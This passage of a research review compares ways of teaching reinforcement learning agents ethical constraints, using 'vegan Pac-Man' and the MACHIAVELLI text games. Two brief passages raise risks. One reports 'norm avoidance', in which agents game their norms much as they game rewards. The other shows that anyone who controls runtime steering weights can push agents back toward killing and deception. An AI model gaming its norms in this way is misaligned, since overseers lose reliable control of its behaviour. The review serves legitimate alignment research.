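Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, offer a more general fix. The paper, which again shares two authors with the IBM work, criticises policy orchestration because users can't extract the constraints or transfer them to another domain. Their method assumes that the demonstrators pursue the known task reward minus an unknown penalty, and infers only the penalty. If this worked perfectly on the Pac-Man demonstrations, it would return a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost and zero for everything else.

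Subtracting IBM's finished weights from the game's points would instead leave a penalty of 447 for winning, because the scale of the learned weights is arbitrary. Glazier and colleagues avoid this by holding the task reward fixed while they infer the penalties. They also assume that the probability of a demonstrator taking a route rises exponentially with its reward, so they infer larger penalties for things people avoid more consistently. This puts the penalties on the same scale as the task reward. They tested the method in small grid worlds, where forbidden squares, moves and colours each carried a penalty of 50.

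Even a cleanly separated penalty may not be a moral one, because it would capture whatever the demonstrators cared about besides the task, which might be a law, a company rule or a habit. Passing Knoks and Slavkovik's test doesn't make an agent's behaviour good either, because the test is about whether moral words have a clear meaning when applied to a system. They discuss a toy problem by Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake people a cake or kill them. They count the problem's "true ethical utility function" as a strength, even though killing three people earns the highest reward in one of its states. They call that moral theory very odd but treat the oddity as a lesser fault.

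One could instead judge the behaviour from outside. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that if someone simply declares a set of norms to be moral, it is natural to call an agent's behaviour moral to the extent that it complies with them. They choose not to assume such a setting, but the Pac-Man test looks very much like one, because the test's designers declared that eating ghosts was undesirable and then counted the ghosts eaten. That count doesn't depend on what is mixed into the agent's reward.

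The objection is also weaker against the IBM team's stated aim, which covered regulations, business guidelines and social norms as well as moral values. Rossi and Mattei give the example of a person whose doctor has recommended a diet, which in Knoks and Slavkovik's terms is a matter of prudence. A method for learning constraints of any kind doesn't need a reward that represents morality alone, and the experiment supports the modest claim that the agent can learn to avoid something its demonstrators avoid. The objection does apply to the title *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, because nothing in the method distinguishes ethical values from other kinds of rule.

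That distinction can matter a good deal in practice. If the demonstrators were employees who obeyed both a safety law and a company preference about packaging, the learned reward would contain a weight for each, but a single λ would balance both against the task. Lowering λ to relax the packaging preference would also weaken the safety law. Rossi and Mattei write that people give moral values and similar constraints priority over their preferences. The orchestrator gives the constraint no such priority. With λ at 0.2, the agent eats as many ghosts as it can, even though it has learned to recognise this as forbidden.

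## Written rules against learned constraints, 2021 to 2026

Later researchers adopted the Pac-Man test more readily than the orchestrator. Most of this work comes from TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, where logicians designed systems that must obey a written rule instead of learning one. They also named the test "vegan Pac-Man".

### A theorem prover that vetoes moves

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues put a checker, called a normative supervisor, between an ordinary, unmodified Q-learning agent and the game. The supervisor reasons in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it.

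"Pac-Man must not eat ghosts" takes one line, but the agent works only with positions and five actions (the four directions and stopping). The supervisor therefore needs further rules to connect the two. Under one of them, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north. Each step then runs as follows:

1. A translator turns the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and whether the ghosts are scared, into logical facts.
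2. A theorem prover derives which of the available moves the norms forbid.
3. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent takes the remaining one with the highest Q-value.
4. If no move remains, the supervisor scores each one by the rules it complies with minus the rules it breaks, allows the highest-scoring moves, and saves a record of the situation.

The team first ran 100 games per setting, then repeated the tests in 2022 with 1,000 games and an agent that had trained for longer. Without supervision, a "hungry" policy, which had learned to chase scared ghosts, ate an average of 1.74 of them per game and scored 1,607.6. With the supervisor, it ate 0.043 per game and scored 1,209.86. A "safe" policy, whose training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, ate 0.02 per game under supervision and scored 1,216.67. The agent won about 91% of games in all these settings.

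The team compared these results with IBM's 0.03 ghosts and 1,268.5 points, but those figures are for πC playing alone. Noothigattu and colleagues published the orchestrated agent's results only as a graph, which may be why nobody has used them for comparison. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) rebuilt the supervisor in a different logic and got similar results (0.031 ghosts, 1,217 points). The graph also caused confusion here, since they describe the orchestrated agent as still eating about one ghost per game at high settings of λ, while the IBM paper reports almost none.

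These numbers can't rank the methods. IBM's 0.03 is three ghosts in 100 games, and the supervised hungry agent ate none in its first 100 games but 43 in the later 1,000. The safe policy, without any supervisor, ate only 0.067 ghosts per game and scored 1,208.11. An agent that avoids all ghosts comes close to vegan behaviour without a norm or a demonstration, so the test is too easy to separate good methods from slightly better ones.

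### Justification, and who knows the rule

Neufeld and colleagues, who designed the supervisor, argue for it more on transparency than on scores. They credit the orchestrator with combining compliant and optimal behaviour seamlessly, but object that its ethical reasoning is "still to a degree implicit" and that it gives no justification for its choices. They also doubt that it would stay transparent with a more complex set of norms.

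The objection seems right. Knowing that πC is in control doesn't justify its move, because a justification has to connect the move to a rule. The supervisor's proof makes that connection. Moving north was off limits because a scared ghost could reach that cell, entering it would count as eating the ghost, and a norm forbids eating ghosts. Someone who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong.

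Written norms are also easier to change. The team made a "vegetarian" Pac-Man that may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones by deleting one rule and keeping the trained agent. Over 1,000 games, it ate an average of 0.79 orange ghosts per game and no blue ones. The IBM method would need new demonstrations, a new πC and a retrained orchestrator for the same change.

Demonstrations are also weak at teaching contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when someone violates another obligation. In a standard example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Hatschka and colleagues wrote a version of Pac-Man in which the player must stand still for one move after eating a ghost. Demonstrators who never eat a ghost can't show an agent what to do after eating one.

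Defenders of IBM's method can reasonably reply that people can only write down the rules they know. Alcaraz (2026) largely concedes this in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, even though it uses explicit norms to supervise agents. Structured norms are not always available, people often have to craft them by hand, and the reasons for suspending or reinstating a norm can be even harder to find. The thesis therefore adds an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically. Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms much as other agents game their rewards, so writing rules down does not fully solve the specification problem.

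The Pac-Man experiment does little to support this reply, though, because IBM's designers knew the rule too. A fair test would need a constraint that people can demonstrate but can't state.

### The cost of checking one move at a time

Even a perfect rule checker could not bring violations to zero, because Pac-Man sometimes has no permitted move. The Vienna team proved that this happens only when a scared ghost closes in from each side of a corridor or corner, or when a scared ghost blocks the only way out of a dead end. Stopping doesn't help, since the ghost may walk into Pac-Man. The rules also don't cover an accident that can happen when Pac-Man and a ghost enter a capsule's cell together. The game makes the ghost scared after Pac-Man has moved, so Pac-Man eats a ghost that was dangerous when Pac-Man chose the move.

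A sensible player would avoid these situations several moves earlier, but the supervisor looks only one move ahead. The team tried to compensate with "cautious" rules that also barred Pac-Man from the capsules, so that no ghost would become scared. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but it won only 13.9% of them and averaged 28.36 points. The barred cells acted as extra dead ends where ghosts could trap it, and the rules kept it from eating a capsule even when that meant losing the game. The policy had also never learned about the ban, so it kept ranking a blocked move first. When its second choice was to stop, Pac-Man stood still until something changed or a ghost caught it. When the team barred whole regions around the capsules, which also contained dots, Pac-Man lost every game.

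Learning has an advantage here. πC trained with a penalty for eating ghosts, so it could in principle learn to stay out of positions that lead to eating one. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, combined written rules with learning by using the theorem prover during training. Whenever the agent takes a forbidden action, it receives a fixed penalty in a second reward, separate from the game's points. Neufeld compares this to a car that must not enter private property. If the car learns about the ban in training, it takes another route from the start instead of having to turn back at the boundary.

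The test used a 5 × 3 maze with one ghost and 11 dots:

| Training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Points and norm penalty | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Points and norm penalty | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Training with the penalty reduced violations but left many, and blocking alone ruined the agent's play. Combining the two produced the most points and wins, and the agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, in the capsule accident.

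### Weighing objectives or ranking them

Neufeld tried the two usual ways of combining an agent's two rewards. The first is a weighted sum, as in the orchestrator's payoff. The second is a strict ranking, in which the agent finds the actions with the fewest expected violations and uses points only to choose among those. Both produced the same policy, with identical results in every column of the table.

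The theoretical explanation for this agreement is a 2021 result by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which Neufeld relies on. They showed that if a policy with the fewest possible violations exists, some weight is large enough to make the weighted sum select the best-scoring policy of that kind, so ranking gives the same result as using a very large weight.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues later ranked several values in a series of papers from 2022 to 2026. As Knoks and Slavkovik describe the system, the agent maximises the reward for the highest value first, then the next, and so on. One of the values is the agent's own objective, called achievement, which can have any rank except first.

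Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to the orchestrator because each moral value has its own reward. But they object that a fixed order makes one moral consideration outweigh another in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. They also doubt that achievement is a moral value. When achievement ranks above another value, the agent learns to sacrifice that value to reach its own goal.

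*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) raises a more practical objection to ranking norms strictly. A self-driving car that ranked avoiding collisions above everything else would never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying parked carries none. The objection also applies to Neufeld's own 2025 work, which used a strict ranking.

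When objectives are strictly ranked, a lower one matters only if the options are equal on the higher one, and under uncertainty two routes almost never carry exactly the same risk. The cautious Pac-Man that preferred losing to eating a capsule had much the same problem as the car that stays in the garage. With weights, a small risk adds only a small expected penalty. If a trip is worth 1, the chance of a collision is one in a million and the penalty is 100,000, the expected penalty is 0.1, which is less than the trip is worth, so the car drives. This is a point in favour of IBM's λ, which at least lets a user set how much a violation counts, although it leaves open how to choose the number.

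### Penalties for written norms

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also chose weights. For each norm, a designer writes a formula that describes a violation, such as "at some point Pac-Man eats a blue or an orange ghost". A small state machine monitors the game, and when the formula becomes true, the agent loses a fixed number of points. The formulas describe violations because an agent rewarded for every compliant step would have a reason to prolong the game.

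The state machines can also express norms that unfold over time, which IBM's four single-step features could not. A neural network receives the machines' states along with the state of the game. The team used two standard learning methods, deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in small steps.

To find the penalties, the team trained agents with 100 different settings and rated each by

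(points ÷ maximum points) + Σ b^rank × (share of possible violations avoided)

with one term in the sum for each norm. A large b comes close to strict ranking, while b near 1 gives all the terms similar importance. The team used 10. In one test with two norms, raising b slightly improved compliance with the more important norm and made compliance with the other much worse.

The search takes a lot of computing time. The longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core, and the team trained five agents per setting, for a total of roughly 2,500 core-hours for one set of norms. The team settled on a penalty of 1,637 points for the vegan norm, about eight times the points for eating a ghost.

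The maze was smaller than IBM's, with 55 dots. Without norms, the DQN agent ate an average of 3.71 of the four ghosts it could eat per game and scored 1,490. With the vegan norm, it ate 0.0089 and scored 869. It lost 621 points, fewer than the roughly 740 the uneaten ghosts would have brought, partly because it won 93% of games instead of 84%. The PPO agent broke the norm slightly less, eating 0.0048 ghosts per game.

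Conflicting norms were harder to learn. The team added a more important norm that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, so the best policy was to eat exactly one. The PPO agent came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in under 4% of games. The DQN agent missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. Agents that learned from screen images had followed the vegan norm well, but they failed to learn good policies when norms conflicted.

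Neufeld and colleagues report fewer violations than two rival methods that plan with written rules (0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game), and fewer than the supervisor or IBM's 0.03. They add that the supervisor and IBM's agent played in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid, which makes their own result look stronger. But the IBM figure is again for πC alone, and the two agents had different tasks. Neufeld's agent lost 1,637 points for every ghost, much as the program that generated IBM's demonstrations lost 1,000, whereas πC had to infer the penalty from that program's games. The comparison shows how well deep learning can obey a known rule, but not whether writing rules works better than learning them.

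### Learned ethics applied to a finished agent

Some researchers still use examples to teach agents ethical constraints, including two of policy orchestration's developers in their 2021 and 2022 papers with Glazier. The recent method most similar to policy orchestration comes from another group, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in the 2026 conference paper *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*. Their method steers an agent after training. They tested it on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games whose choices are labeled for killing, deception, theft and other harms. They used only ten because each agent takes hours to train.

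The agent first learns to earn points, like πR. Separately, the researchers train one text classifier per kind of harm on labelled scenes from other games. The classifiers were right about 89% of the time on average. At each choice, the system turns a classifier's output into probabilities that favour the less harmful options and mixes them with the agent's own:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

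The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and has the same role as λ, but changing it requires no retraining. In the results below, violations are scaled so that a random player's equal 100, and points are a percentage of those available. Each steered agent was directed away from one kind of harm. Their points and total violations are averages over all steered agents, while each of the last two columns covers only the agents steered against that column's harm.

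| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.67 | 162.05 | 162.21 | 141.78 |
| Penalised for harm in training | 27.65 | 105.70 | 102.31 | 98.38 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 100.97 | 78.91 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 50.41 | 64.56 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering beats training-time methods on ethical behaviour, and it does produce fewer violations, with a wide margin for killing at α = 1. But the agent penalised in training lost only about 2 of its 30 percentage points, while steering at α = 0.5 lost almost half of them for a similar total of violations. At α = 1 the classifier makes every choice and the agent scores no better than a random player, whereas πC could play Pac-Man well on its own.

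Mujtaba and colleagues use the same α in every scene, which may be one reason for the loss. If the agent draws its action from the mixed probabilities, the effect is the same as tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide whether the agent or the classifier chooses. In a scene where no option involves killing, a classifier for killing should score all the options about equally, so its choice is close to random. IBM's orchestrator learned to use πC when a ghost was scared and πR otherwise, but Mujtaba and colleagues did not test a version that learns when to intervene.

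Steering against one harm can also encourage another. Across the games, killing and physical harm tended to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the stories. The researchers also steered agents towards harm after training them with penalties, and killing and deception rose nearly to the levels of the agent trained on points alone. Anyone who can set the weights while the agent is running can therefore undo much of its earlier ethical training.
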